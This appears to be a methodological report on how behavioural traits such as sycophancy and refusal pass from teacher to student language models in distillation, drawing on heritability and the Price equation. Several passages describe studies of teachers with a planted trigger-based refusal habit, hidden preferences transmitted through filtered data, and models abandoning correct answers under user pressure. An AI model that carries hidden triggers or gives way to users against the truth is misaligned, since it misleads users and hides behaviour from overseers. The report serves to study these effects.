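# Measuring how far student models inherit their teachers' behavioral traits

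## Distillation, behavioral traits and heritability

Distillation is a way of training one language model, the student, with the help of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to move the skills of a large, expensive model into a smaller one, although *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) also describes using it to combine several specialist models into one. Besides the skills the developer wants, a student can end up with some of its teacher's habits, such as giving in when a user insists on a wrong answer or turning down requests that other models would answer.

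Biologists have long measured how strongly a trait such as height passes from parents to offspring by plotting offspring against parents and taking the slope of the fitted line. Researchers can make a similar plot for student and teacher models, but it needs some care because a student learns from its teacher in ways that have no close parallel in biology.

### Four ways to learn from a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Forms of distillation differ in how much of this information the student receives from the teacher, and in which of the two models generates the text.

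The simplest form of distillation is training on the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large number of prompts, and the student learns to predict those answers token by token, just as it would learn from human-written text. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning, and it requires only the teacher's output, not its probabilities. For example, the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working through software problems. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines this pair.

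Text hides a good deal of what the teacher computed. Suppose that, at the start of a reply to a doubtful request, the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 60% and "Sure" 30%. The finished answer contains one of the two and no sign of how close the call was. In probability matching the student learns from the whole distribution. If q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and p(a) the student's, training reduces the quantity

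−Σ q(a) log p(a),

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Song and Zheng split this into two parts: the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change, and a measure of the distance between the two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when they coincide. The idea goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where the teacher's probabilities go by the name of "soft targets". That paper already remarks that the small model typically cannot match them exactly.

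Both methods usually train the student on text it didn't write. When the student then generates its own text, it makes mistakes and has to continue from contexts that never appeared in its training. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but are played from positions a novice rarely reaches. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores each token. A common score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's, so training reinforces tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does and discourages the rest. Dispositions can transfer even though the student never trains on text the teacher wrote, as *Imprinting* (2026) found with teachers that differ in how readily they accept harm.

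Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the student's starting point. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the student learns from the difference between two teachers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a case of this in the open model OLMo 3, whose training data included 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B as the chosen model and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. Training the same student on the chosen responses alone raised its sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO did, so the rejected responses evidently contributed to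 the increase.

The form of training matters for refusal too. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a planted habit of refusing whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The teachers did so almost without fail. Students that learned from sampled text picked up little of the habit, while students that learned from the probabilities could pick up substantially more. So it makes little sense to ask how strongly students inherit refusal without saying how they trained. (The result concerns a narrow, conditional habit, and a teacher's general readiness to refuse may behave differently.)

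### Trait scores

In this report, a behavioral trait is a tendency one can count. A trait score is the rate at which a model shows the behavior on a set of test items, usually in percent.

Sycophancy is a tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. Blank and colleagues test for it in two turns. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a benchmark of factual questions. The user then objects, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The score is the share of cases in which the model switches from its correct answer to a wrong one. The researchers ran 1,000 questions against each of 11 objections of varying force and averaged the results. Every model in the study could answer all 1,000 questions correctly before the objection, so a switch reflects pressure more than ignorance.

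To measure refusal, a tester might ask the model how to get into a neighbor's house without a key. The score is the percentage of such requests that the model declines. To measure a stated value, the tester asks the model what it favors. The simplest items measure preferences. For example, the tester asks the model to name its favorite animal and counts how often it says "owl".

T is the teacher's score, S is the student's score after training, and B is the score of the student's base model, which here means the student just before the training in question. (Many researchers use "base model" only for a model fresh from its first training on raw text.) For example, OLMo 3's base model for the preference stage had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The model gave way to the user 12% of the time before the preference stage (B = 12) and 32% of the time after it (S = 32).

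### Heritability from Galton onward

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), the English statistician Francis Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. On average, children's heights differed from the population average by two-thirds as much as their mid-parent's height did, and in the same direction. For example, a couple whose mid-parent height was three inches above the average would have children about two inches above it. The same fraction applied to short couples.

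Galton attributed the shortfall to more distant ancestors, who were average on the whole and diluted the parents' contribution. The modern explanation is that part of what makes a parent tall, such as a good diet in childhood, does not pass to the child through the genes.

The modern definition makes this precise, and *Heritability in the genomics era* (2008) credits it to Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. Take the variance of a trait across a population, V_P. Some of it comes from differences in genes and some from differences in environment. Within the genetic part, let V_A be the variance from gene effects that simply add up. Heritability in the narrow sense is the ratio

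h² = V_A / V_P,

a number between 0 and 1. There is also a broad-sense version that counts all genetic variance, but the narrow one is what breeders use to predict how a herd or a crop will respond to selection, and it is the one that the slope estimates.

With a single parent, the slope is half the heritability. A child gets half its genes from each parent, so the covariance between a father's height and his child's is ½V_A. Dividing by the variance among fathers, V_P, gives a slope of ½h². Averaging the two parents' heights leaves the covariance at ½V_A but halves the variance of the predictor, so the slope becomes h². This assumes that people do not choose partners of similar height and that parents and children do not resemble each other because of upbringing. Galton's numbers follow this pattern. His later book, *Natural Inheritance*, puts a son's average deviation at one-third of a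 single parent's.

Heritability is a property of a population. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, describe treating it as a property of the trait as a common error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* records the geneticist Richard Lewontin's complaint that people attribute it to individuals. If height has a heritability of 0.8 in some population, then four-fifths of the variance in height among those people, in the conditions they grew up in, is associated with additive genetic differences. It doesn't mean that four-fifths of any one person's height comes from their genes, because a single person has no variance to divide.

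A trait's heritability can change when conditions change. Lala and Feldman cite a substantial rise in the heritability of fertility in the United States over the mid-twentieth century. Researchers attribute the rise to looser norms about childbearing, which gave people more choice and so allowed genetic differences to have more influence. High heritability also does not make a trait hard to alter. Estimates of the heritability of IQ are often high, yet American scores rose by 18 points between 1947 and 2002, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

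The same caution applies to models. A slope measured across nine teachers with one training recipe describes only those teachers and that recipe. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which follows a trait through successive students, states that its small and partly selected set of teachers does not provide a population estimate.

### How far the comparison goes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a heritable trait, at its simplest, as one in which offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. This requires descent, variation and some way to measure resemblance, all of which distillation supplies, but it does not require genes.

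A student's teacher is often on record. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B know which model wrote its training data, and *Agent trajectories as programs* found that the student adopted the teacher's full repertoire of actions. However, one pair cannot give a slope relating students' traits to their teachers', because it doesn't show whether another teacher would have produced a different student. Traits also vary widely between models. In tests by Blank and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. Students can also rank in the same order as their teachers. *Imprinting* used an ordinary Qwen3-32B teacher, a harm-avoiding version of it, and a harm-accepting version. For each of three student models, the student of the ordinary teacher scored between the students of the other two teachers on harm avoidance.

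We can use data like these to estimate the teacher-student slope, b, which is the expected difference in the student's score for each one-point difference in the teacher's. The slope also appears in the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary theory that separates the change in a population's average trait into the parts due to selection and transmission.

Distillation is closer to culture than to genetics in that the student learns traits from its teacher. Lala and Feldman describe models in which children learn a trait from their parents, which makes the trait look highly heritable even though no gene carries it. Accounting for such learning lowers estimates of the heritability of IQ from 0.5–0.8 to 0.29–0.42. Geneticists try to exclude this learning from their estimates, whereas studies of distillation try to measure it. Those studies need to exclude the effect of common descent,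 since a teacher and a student may resemble each other because both were developed from the same earlier model.

Without genes, though, a student's slope on its teacher, b, can't be converted into a heritability the way a slope on one parent can. That conversion works because the share of genes a child receives from each parent is known in advance, and nothing fixes what a student receives from its teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that a student can perform well while its predictions differ substantially from its teacher's, and that this depends heavily on the choice of data and the training procedure. The slope also has no upper limit, and could exceed 1 if training exaggerates the teacher's habit. It would probably be negative for a teacher that writes the rejected responses in preference training.

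Student models also differ from biological offspring in their number of parents. Most have one teacher, so there is no reason to double the regression slope, as a geneticist would when using data from only one parent. But some have many teachers. A further 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the preferred and rejected responses. For data like that, a "parent's score" can only be some weighted average.

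A student's score on its own is weak evidence about its teacher, because the student already had a score, B, before the teacher contributed, whereas a child has no height before its parents contribute to it. How much that earlier training contributes is disputed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three models at successive stages of training and concluded that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning, with preference training often adding little or nothing. Blank and colleagues, however, found that sycophancy in OLMo 3 more than doubled at the preference stage. The two studies used different tests, which may explain some of the gap. The choice of data probably matters too, because Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy fell slightly at the same stage in the published versions of another model, Tülu 3, but more than doubled when they retrained it on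 pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B.

Finally, developers routinely filter the data a student learns from, whereas parents do not edit the genes they pass on. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the teacher is a model instructed to love owls. It writes number sequences or chess moves, and a filter removes any output that refers to owls before the student sees it. A different filter, or none, could give a different slope with the same teacher and student. The experimenters also train a control student on output from the same model without the instruction, since training on number sequences might shift a model's answers regardless of their source.

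Suppose one teacher refuses 60% of harmful requests and another refuses 70%, and each trains a student from the same base model by the same recipe. On average, the students will differ by ten percentage points if the slope of student refusal rate against teacher refusal rate is 1, and by three points if it is 0.3. If the slope is 0, the choice of teacher makes no difference to refusal. The question is how large the slope is for a given trait and how to measure it.

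## What the teacher-student slope measures in the Price equation

A slope of 0.3 is enough to predict how far apart the students of two teachers will be on average. Predicting whether students as a group will be more sycophantic than their teachers also requires knowing which teachers have the most students and how high the regression line is. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, accounts for all three.

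### Deriving the equation

Take a group of teachers. Each has a trait score T and w students, whose average score is S. (Biologists call w the parent's fitness. Here it is only a count.) Let mean( ) and E[ ] both stand for the plain average across teachers, with each teacher counted once. The average score of all the students is then E[wS]/mean(w), because a teacher with four students contributes four times as much as a teacher with one. The change in the average from teachers to students is

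change = E[wS]/mean(w) − mean(T).

Now write each student score as the teacher's score plus the difference between them, S = T + (S − T). This splits E[wS] into E[wT] and E[w(S − T)]. By the definition of covariance, E[wT] equals Cov(w,T) + mean(w)·mean(T). After division by mean(w), the two copies of mean(T) cancel, which leaves the Price equation:

change = Cov(w,T)/mean(w) + E[w(S − T)]/mean(w).

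The first part is the selection term, D, which is positive when high-scoring teachers have more students than low-scoring ones. The second part is the transmission term, the average difference between students' scores and their own teachers' scores, counting each teacher once per student.

The derivation doesn't depend on how students learn. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price Equation and the Causal Analysis of Evolutionary Change*, call the equation a statistical identity, and it holds for any set of scores. It therefore predicts nothing by itself, because calculating the right-hand side requires the students' scores.

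Suppose four teachers give in to the user 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, and every student's score lies exactly on the line S = 12 + 0.4T, where S is the student's percentage and T is its teacher's.

| Teacher's score (T) | Number of students (w) | Each student's score (S) | S − T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 16 | +6 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 24 | −6 |
| 40 | 4 | 28 | −12 |

The four teachers average 25. Counting each teacher once per student raises the average to 31.25, so the selection term is +6.25. The eight students average 24.5, which is 6.75 below 31.25, so the transmission term is −6.75. The two terms sum to −0.5, the change in the mean from teachers to students. Developers used the sycophantic teachers most, and more sycophantic teachers produced more sycophantic students, yet the students are slightly less sycophantic on average than the teachers.

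### Where the slope enters

Real students won't lie exactly on a line. Fit one anyway, with one point per teacher, and write S = a + bT + e, where a is the intercept, b the teacher-student slope and e the residual, or distance from the line. Least-squares fitting makes the residuals average zero and leaves them uncorrelated with T. Substituting for S in the transmission term gives

transmission = a + (b − 1)·[mean(T) + D] + Cov(w,e)/mean(w).

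The square bracket is the teachers' average with each counted once per student, 31.25 in the example. Adding the selection term gives the whole change:

change = a + (b − 1)·mean(T) + b·D + Cov(w,e)/mean(w).

For the four teachers this is 12 − 15 + 2.5 + 0 = −0.5, as before.

The slope alone therefore does not determine the transmission term. With the same teachers and the same slope of 0.4, an intercept of 18.75 would make transmission zero and an intercept of 20 would make it +1.25. A slope of 1 with an intercept of −5 would make it −5, even though every difference between teachers would reappear in full among their students. Comparing the average student with the average teacher also can't show whether the choice of teacher mattered. If all eight students scored 24.5 whoever taught them, the slope would be zero, but the transmission term would still be −6.75.

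The product b·D shows the slope's contribution most clearly. Developers' preference for sycophantic teachers raised the teachers' average by 6.25 points, and 2.5 of those points passed to the students. The slope b is the fraction of a difference between teachers that remains between their students after training.

The slope also has a practical advantage over the equation's two terms, which both depend on the particular mix of teachers. Price himself noticed a similar problem. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he wrote to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. In the example, teachers have 0.1 more students for each extra point of sycophancy. If the teachers' scores were half as spread out and that rate stayed the same,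 D would shrink to a quarter of its size. The slope would not change, provided that the relationship between teachers' and students' scores is a straight line.

*The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* uses the same three-part split to compare genetic inheritance with inheritance through chemical marks on DNA, behavior, and symbols such as language. The paper assumes that how a trait is inherited does not affect which parents reproduce within a single generation, so any difference must come from the slope or from a bias in transmission. It concludes that the four kinds of inheritance do not form distinct clusters in their effect on evolutionary change. The same comparison would suit forms of distillation. For example, training students on a teacher's text and training them to match its probabilities might produce equally sycophantic students on average but have quite different slopes.

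### The intercept and the student's base model

Suppose all students start from one base model with score B, and training moves each of them a fraction b of the way toward its teacher. Then S = B + b(T − B), and the intercept is (1 − b)·B. In the example, 0.6·B = 12%, so B = 20%. Training lowered the score of the 10% teacher's student from 20% to 16%, left the 20% teacher's student at 20%, and raised the 40% teacher's four students to 28%.

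The transmission term compares students with their teachers rather than with their own starting point, so it is negative even though training made six of the eight students more sycophantic and raised the students' average from 20 to 24.5. The students began 11.25 points below the teachers' weighted average and closed 40% of that gap, which left them 6.75 points below it.

The children Galton studied also fell back toward the average of their parents' population. A student's score instead falls back toward its base model's score, which need not equal the teachers' average.

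The intercept also includes any shift that fine-tuning causes regardless of the teacher. A base model at 10% plus a general shift of 6 points would produce an intercept of 12 (0.6 × 10 + 6), the same as a base model at 20% with no shift, so the regression can't separate the two cases. Measuring B directly or training a matched control student could separate them. If the students come from several base models, and sycophantic teachers tend to train students whose base models were already sycophantic, the slope itself would rise, which is the problem of shared ancestry.

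### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the response to selection with a much shorter formula. In the notation used here it is

change = b·D,

the slope times the selection term, where b is the slope on the average of both parents. They can predict how much taller or heavier the next generation will be before it is born, using a slope from earlier generations.

The formula follows from the longer equation when two terms are zero. The first, a + (b − 1)·mean(T), is zero if students would match the teachers' average when every teacher had the same number of students. The second is the residual term, Cov(w,e). *The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* notes that most work in population genetics drops both. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains why this is usually safe for genes. DNA copying is accurate and mutation is random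 with respect to function, so offspring do not differ from their parents in any consistent direction except in special cases.

Student models have no such guarantee. For the four teachers, the breeder's equation predicts that the mean will rise by 2.5 points, but it falls by 0.5. The prediction would be right if the base model scored 25, the same as the average teacher. A forecast also needs the slope to stay the same from one generation to the next. Okasha and Otsuka point out that past observations alone can't justify this assumption, and a developer who changes the data filter or training method between generations may well violate it.

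The breeder's reasoning has at least one precedent in engineering. In *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution*, De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues (2021) used an evolutionary algorithm to breed robots made of bricks and joints, selecting for speed in populations of 100 over 50 generations. They regressed each offspring's traits on the average of its parents' traits, as Galton had done with height. They compared two ways of encoding a robot. In the direct encoding, the genome is a tree in which each node stands for one module of the body. In the indirect encoding, it is a set of rewriting rules (an L-system) that a program applies repeatedly to produce the body.

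In the first generation, the slope for speed was 0.74 with the tree and 0.35 with the rewriting rules. The tree had the higher slope on all five listed traits, with slopes from 0.65 to 0.83, compared with 0.35 to 0.67 for the rules. Consistent with the breeder's equation, the tree-encoded robots also gained speed faster at first, even though the rule-encoded population began with more variation in speed and some faster individuals. The robots all lived on the same flat ground, so differences in environment can't explain the results. The comparison is imperfect because the encodings also built the robots' controllers differently, which could affect speed and balance.

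The study is a useful precedent for distillation because it shows that the slope can depend heavily on how a trait passes from parent to offspring. In later generations, the L-system robots became nearly identical in most traits, and the estimated slopes varied widely. De Carlo and colleagues explain that a regression is unreliable when the data points are tightly clustered. A study of five teachers that all refuse between 60% and 63% of harmful requests would have the same problem.

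### When the residuals matter

Suppose that the four groups of students score 18, 18, 22 and 30 instead of 16, 20, 24 and 28. The best-fitting line is still S = 12 + 0.4T. The residuals are +2, −2, −2 and +2, and the teacher with the most students has a positive one. Cov(w,e)/mean(w) is +0.5, so the mean stays the same instead of falling by half a point.

A non-zero Cov(w,e) means that popular teachers have students who are either more or less sycophantic than the teachers' own scores would predict. This could happen because developers with a popular teacher train for longer, or because developers try several teachers and keep using the ones whose students please users. In the second case, the students' behavior influences w. The term could also be non-zero by chance, since there are only four teachers.

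Fitting the line with one point per student makes the residual term disappear and, for these eight students, raises the slope from 0.40 to 0.46. Both slopes are valid, but 0.40 treats the four teachers as equally informative, while 0.46 describes the actual students and gives half the weight to a single teacher. A study should report which slope it used.

Many models never teach another model, so S doesn't exist for them. They have zero weight in the transmission term but still count in the selection term. Adding an unused model at 50% to the example would raise the teachers' average to 30 and reduce D from 6.25 to 1.25. Okasha and Otsuka discuss what to assume about parents without offspring when estimating a slope. Ideally, the estimate would use the offspring they would have had, but biologists can't observe these, so it is more practical to leave these parents out. Researchers who study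 distillation can train the missing student.

### Lessons and doubts from cultural evolution

People who study culture have had to think harder about the transmission term than geneticists have. Nettle illustrates this by simulating 1,000 singers who pass on songs over 20 generations. Each learner copied five members of the previous generation, and Nettle measured how unpredictable the songs were.

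He ran three versions. In the first, learners preferred singers with simple songs and copied them without bias. In the second, they chose singers at random but simplified the songs slightly as they forgot details. In the third, they preferred singers with elaborate songs but simplified the songs by more than enough to offset that preference. The average song became simpler in all three, along almost identical curves. The third version has the same structure as the four-teacher example, where selection and transmission have opposite effects and the effect of transmission is larger. If we knew only that each generation of models was less sycophantic than the one before, we couldn't tell which of these processes was responsible.

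Nettle expects transmission to account for more of the change in culture than in genetics, because people reconstruct what they learn and their memories and habits push the result in consistent directions. He cites experiments in which each participant reproduces what the previous one produced. Every participant has exactly one successor, so there is no selection, but the material still quickly changes in systematic ways, such as toward more regular grammar. Eriksson and Coultas, whose work Nettle describes, measured both selection and transmission in one study by looking at which stories people chose to read and how they altered them in retelling. Both steps favored disgusting content.

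Yet Nettle doubts that culture is a system of inheritance except as a metaphor. Inheritance requires influence to run in one direction, and we must be able to say which ancestors influenced which descendants, and how strongly. Influence runs both ways when two colleagues revise a theory by sending drafts back and forth, since each is both ancestor and descendant. If a song owes something to most of the songs its singer has ever heard, we can't trace its ancestry in this way, and Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that having too many parents amounts to having none.

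Influence runs one way more often in distillation than in human culture, because a teacher's weights normally stay fixed while its student trains, even in on-policy distillation. The second requirement is harder to meet when a student has many teachers, because the slope then depends on how the researcher averages the teachers' scores.

### Whether the terms describe causes

The equation does not justify saying that selection caused the rise of 6.25 points in the example or that transmission caused the fall of 6.75. For instance, cheap models might attract more developers and also happen to be more sycophantic. D would then be positive even though no developer had chosen a teacher for its sycophancy.

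Okasha and Otsuka find a further problem, which remains even if selection means only an association between w and T. They compare the actual change with what it would have been without each factor. If every student had matched its teacher exactly, the mean would have risen by 6.25 instead of falling by 0.5, so imperfect transmission made a difference of −6.75. If all four teachers had had two students each, the mean would have fallen by 3, so selection made a difference of +2.5. These differences add up to −4.25, but the actual change was −0.5. The effects overlap because imperfect transmission removes part of what selection adds. When there is any selection, the differences add up to the actual change only if the slope is 1.

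*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a different form of the equation, in which the selection term is the covariance between w and the *students'* scores and the transmission term is the plain average of S − T. For the four teachers, these terms are +2.5 and −3. The selection term now equals the difference that selection made, but the transmission term no longer equals the difference that transmission made. Okasha and Otsuka conclude that no version is correct for every case, and that a causal reading needs a causal model from outside the equation. In the simplest such model, the parent's trait affects both the number of offspring and the offspring's trait, and nothing else links those two. This model would not fit distillation if, for example, more capable teachers both attracted more students and passed on their habits more completely.

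Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that Okasha and Otsuka set aside unmeasured common causes for simplicity and rely on a poorly justified account of what would have happened otherwise. He prefers to take partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side, which measure how much the change responds to a small shift in one quantity while the others stay fixed. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* also favors a simpler approach. It treats the Price equation as a version of the product rule from calculus and argues that causal attribution by counterfactuals follows from first principles, without the elaborate formalism of earlier work.

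Using derivatives still requires causal assumptions. In the four-teacher example, raising the slope by 0.1 with the intercept fixed would raise the students' average by about 3.1 points. But if the intercept reflects the pull of a base model at 20%, it must fall as the slope rises, and the average would rise by only about 1.1 points. Choosing between these answers requires knowing how training works.

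A more direct remedy for experimenters is to assign teachers at random to copies of one base model and train the same number of students from each. The slope then measures the effect of switching teachers. But teachers that differ in sycophancy may also differ in other ways that matter, which is a reason to make all the teachers from a single model and alter only the trait.

### Whether a straight line is good enough

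The meaning of the regression coefficients in the Price equation is disputed. In *The Generalized Price Equation*, van Veelen (2024) shows that every statistical model with a constant and a linear term has its own Price-like equation. Fitting a line, a quadratic or a cubic each produces an identity that is true of the data. In his view, the coefficients are meaningful only if the model matches the process that generated the data, and the original regression form of the equation matches only a linear process. He gives the example of two parents, one with a certain gene and two offspring, the other with neither. The regression coefficient is exactly 2 and the equation balances, but the gene's effect on fertility can't be inferred from two individuals.

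His argument concerns the regression of fitness on genes, but it applies equally well to the regression of students on teachers. A straight line fitted to the students who scored 18, 18, 22 and 30 has a slope of 0.4 and leaves residuals. The curve S = 22 − 0.6T + 0.02T² passes through all four points exactly, so the residual term vanishes. The coefficient on T is now −0.6, and the curve's slope is −0.2 at a teacher score of 10 and 1.0 at a score of 40. The non-zero Cov(w,e) may therefore have reflected only a curved relationship, not a problem with how developers chose or used the popular teacher.

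Fitting a straight line can reasonably be defended. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, writes that the regression coefficient does not require a linear relationship, because it is the best least-squares fit to whatever pattern exists. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, argues that the Price equation is valuable mainly as a general theory of selection, not as a predictor of evolutionary change.

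That defense works for describing existing students but is much weaker for predicting new ones. For a teacher that gives way 60% of the time, the line predicts a student that gives way 36% of the time, while the curve predicts 58%. Four teachers are too few to determine which is right, and training students from teachers at the high end of the range would be the most informative test.

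## Separating inheritance from shared ancestry

Shared ancestry can make a line fitted to real teachers and students slope upward even if no student learned anything from its teacher. This risk is common because developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one from the same family.

Shared upbringing causes the same problem in genetics. *Heritability of telomere variation* advises against simple parent–offspring regression when relatives share an environment, because the shared environment inflates the heritability estimate.

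### Confounding and moderation

A shared base model can affect the slope in two ways. It can act as a confounder, making teacher and student alike without any transfer, which is an error that a study should remove. It can also act as a moderator, strengthening real transfer so that a student picks up more of a trait from a related teacher than from an unrelated one. A study should report this second effect because it is a real property of distillation.

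There is good evidence that related models resemble each other without one teaching the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they had the same developer or base architecture.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether such habits come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both models' instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. Then they measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number in the question influence the answer. Models with the same pretrained starting point had more similar bias profiles than models with the same fine-tuning data. Two pretrained models are a small sample, but results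 from versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned also supported the finding.

Moderation has a precedent in theories of cultural inheritance. In *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976) describe their earlier model, in which a child's trait depends on the average of its parents' traits, with a slope that depends on the child's genes. In distillation, the student's base model would take the place of the genes, and experiments with implanted preferences do show stronger transfer between models with a common base.

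Suppose the slope is 0.5 for pairs with the same base model and 0.1 for unrelated pairs. A study with equal numbers of each might report 0.3, which is wrong for both. If a study derives every teacher and student from one base model, B is the same for all of them and can't confound the estimate. But the resulting slope of 0.5 would badly overstate transfer between unrelated models.

### How much confounding adds to the slope

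Suppose that a student's score depends on both its teacher and its base model:

S = a + bT + cB + e.

From here on, b is the slope with the base model held fixed, which is the part due to transfer. The coefficient c is the share of the base model's score that survives training, and e is uncorrelated with T and B. If we regress S on T alone, the slope is Cov(S,T)/Var(T). Substituting for S gives

raw slope = b + c·Cov(B,T)/Var(T).

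Suppose b = 0.3, c = 0.6 and Cov(B,T) = 50, and the teachers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so Var(T) = 100. The raw slope is then 0.3 + 0.6 × 50/100 = 0.6, twice the true value of b. With no transfer (b = 0), the slope would still be 0.3.

The error can also be negative, for example if developers choose a firm teacher for a base model that gives in too easily. If Cov(B,T) were −50, the raw slope would be zero and real transfer would go unnoticed.

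### Why subtracting the base score over-corrects

An obvious remedy is to analyze how much each student changed, S − B, instead of its final score. In the example, regressing S − B on T gives a slope of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is now too low. Only 0.6 of each base-model point survived training, but subtraction removes the whole point. The general formula is

change-score slope = b − (1 − c)·Cov(B,T)/Var(T),

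which equals b only if c = 1 or if B is unrelated to T. If training moves each student a fraction b of the way toward its teacher, then c = 1 − b, so the change score gives the wrong answer whenever there is transfer and B is correlated with T.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, simulated the effect of waist size on later insulin levels. They set the true total effect at 0.200 and estimated it in three ways.

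| Role of the starting insulin level | Final level alone | Change in level | Final level, adjusted for starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to waist size | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Influences waist size | 0.351 | 0.119 | 0.200 |
| Influenced by waist size | 0.200 | −0.031 | 0.050 |

In the middle row, as in the example above, the raw estimate is too high, the change score is too low, and including the starting level as a covariate gives the right answer. Likewise, regressing S on both T and B recovers 0.3.

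The bottom row could apply to distillation if the student's base model had already trained on the same teacher's text. B would then include some of what the student inherited, and adjusting for it would leave only the effect of the latest training stage. To estimate the total effect, a researcher would need to measure B on a version of the model from before it first trained on the teacher's text, if one still exists.

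Adjusting for B also assumes that a single score captures everything relevant about the base model. The results of Itzhak and colleagues give reason to doubt this. In one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgments of valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning, on a scale from −1 to 1. After each model's original fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. The fine-tuning data differed, so the base models don't explain the whole gap. But the researchers conclude that pretraining leaves biases that show up only after fine-tuning, and a covariate measured before fine-tuning would miss these.

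### Matched control students

A matched control student deals with latent tendencies better, because it goes through the training too. It has the same base model, prompts and recipe as the student of interest, but its teacher lacks the trait. If the control student's score is S₀ and its teacher's is T₀, subtracting one equation from the other gives

S − S₀ = b(T − T₀) + (e − e₀).

Subtracting the trait rate of the unmodified teacher's student from that of the modified teacher's student cancels the base model's contribution and any general shift from fine-tuning. For example, suppose a teacher refuses 70% of harmful requests and its unmodified version refuses 50%. If their students refuse 46% and 40%, the students differ by 6 percentage points and the teachers by 20, so the transfer ratio is 6/20 = 0.3.

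With many such pairs, a researcher needs to use differences on both sides of the regression. Regressing S − S₀ on T alone would over-correct in another way. If the unmodified teachers' scores rise by half a point for each point of T, the slope would be 0.15.

Saad Saoud (2026), in *Machine Zygote*, applies similar logic to simulated agents, each of which develops from a mixture of two parents' "genomes" (lists of 102 numbers). He replaced one parent's genome in 60 matched backgrounds while keeping the mutations, mixing pattern and developmental noise the same. This changed the offspring's gait frequency more than keeping both parents and redrawing the mutations did, by 0.9 or 2.2 standardized units depending on which parent he replaced.

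Distillation studies should include a similar comparison. They could train a second student from the same teacher with a different random seed to measure how much two students differ by chance.

Control students roughly double the cost of training. They also add noise. If the residuals of a student and its control are independent and each has a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 11.3 points. More fundamentally, released models rarely come with a control student, and outsiders usually can't train one without the original data and recipe.

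### Assigning traits at random

Confounding requires a correlation between B and T. An experimenter can break that correlation by fine-tuning several teachers from each of several base models to show randomly chosen levels of the trait. On average, Cov(B,T) is then zero, and all three analyses in the table agree.

Reproduction provides a natural version of this experiment. Full siblings share half of their genes on average, but the actual share varies by chance at conception. *How to estimate heritability* describes a method that uses this variation to test whether sibling pairs that share more genes are also more alike. The variation is approximately independent of most environmental influences.

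Random assignment assumes that fine-tuning changes only the trait of interest. If training a teacher to refuse more also makes its answers shorter, any change in the students might come from the shorter answers. Random assignment also assumes that an artificially added trait passes to students the same way as one acquired through ordinary training, which may not be true. Even with randomization, the slope still depends on how closely the students are related to their teachers.

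### Crossing teachers with base models

Biologists separate the effects of upbringing from those of descent by cross-fostering, moving young animals to other parents soon after birth. *The Double Pedigree* proposes a version for behavior that animals learn from those around them. Half of the young stay in their original nest, where their genetic and cultural ancestors are the same. The other half move to a nest in a group with different habits, so their genetic and cultural ancestors differ. A student model also has two lines of descent, one through its base model and the other through its teacher.

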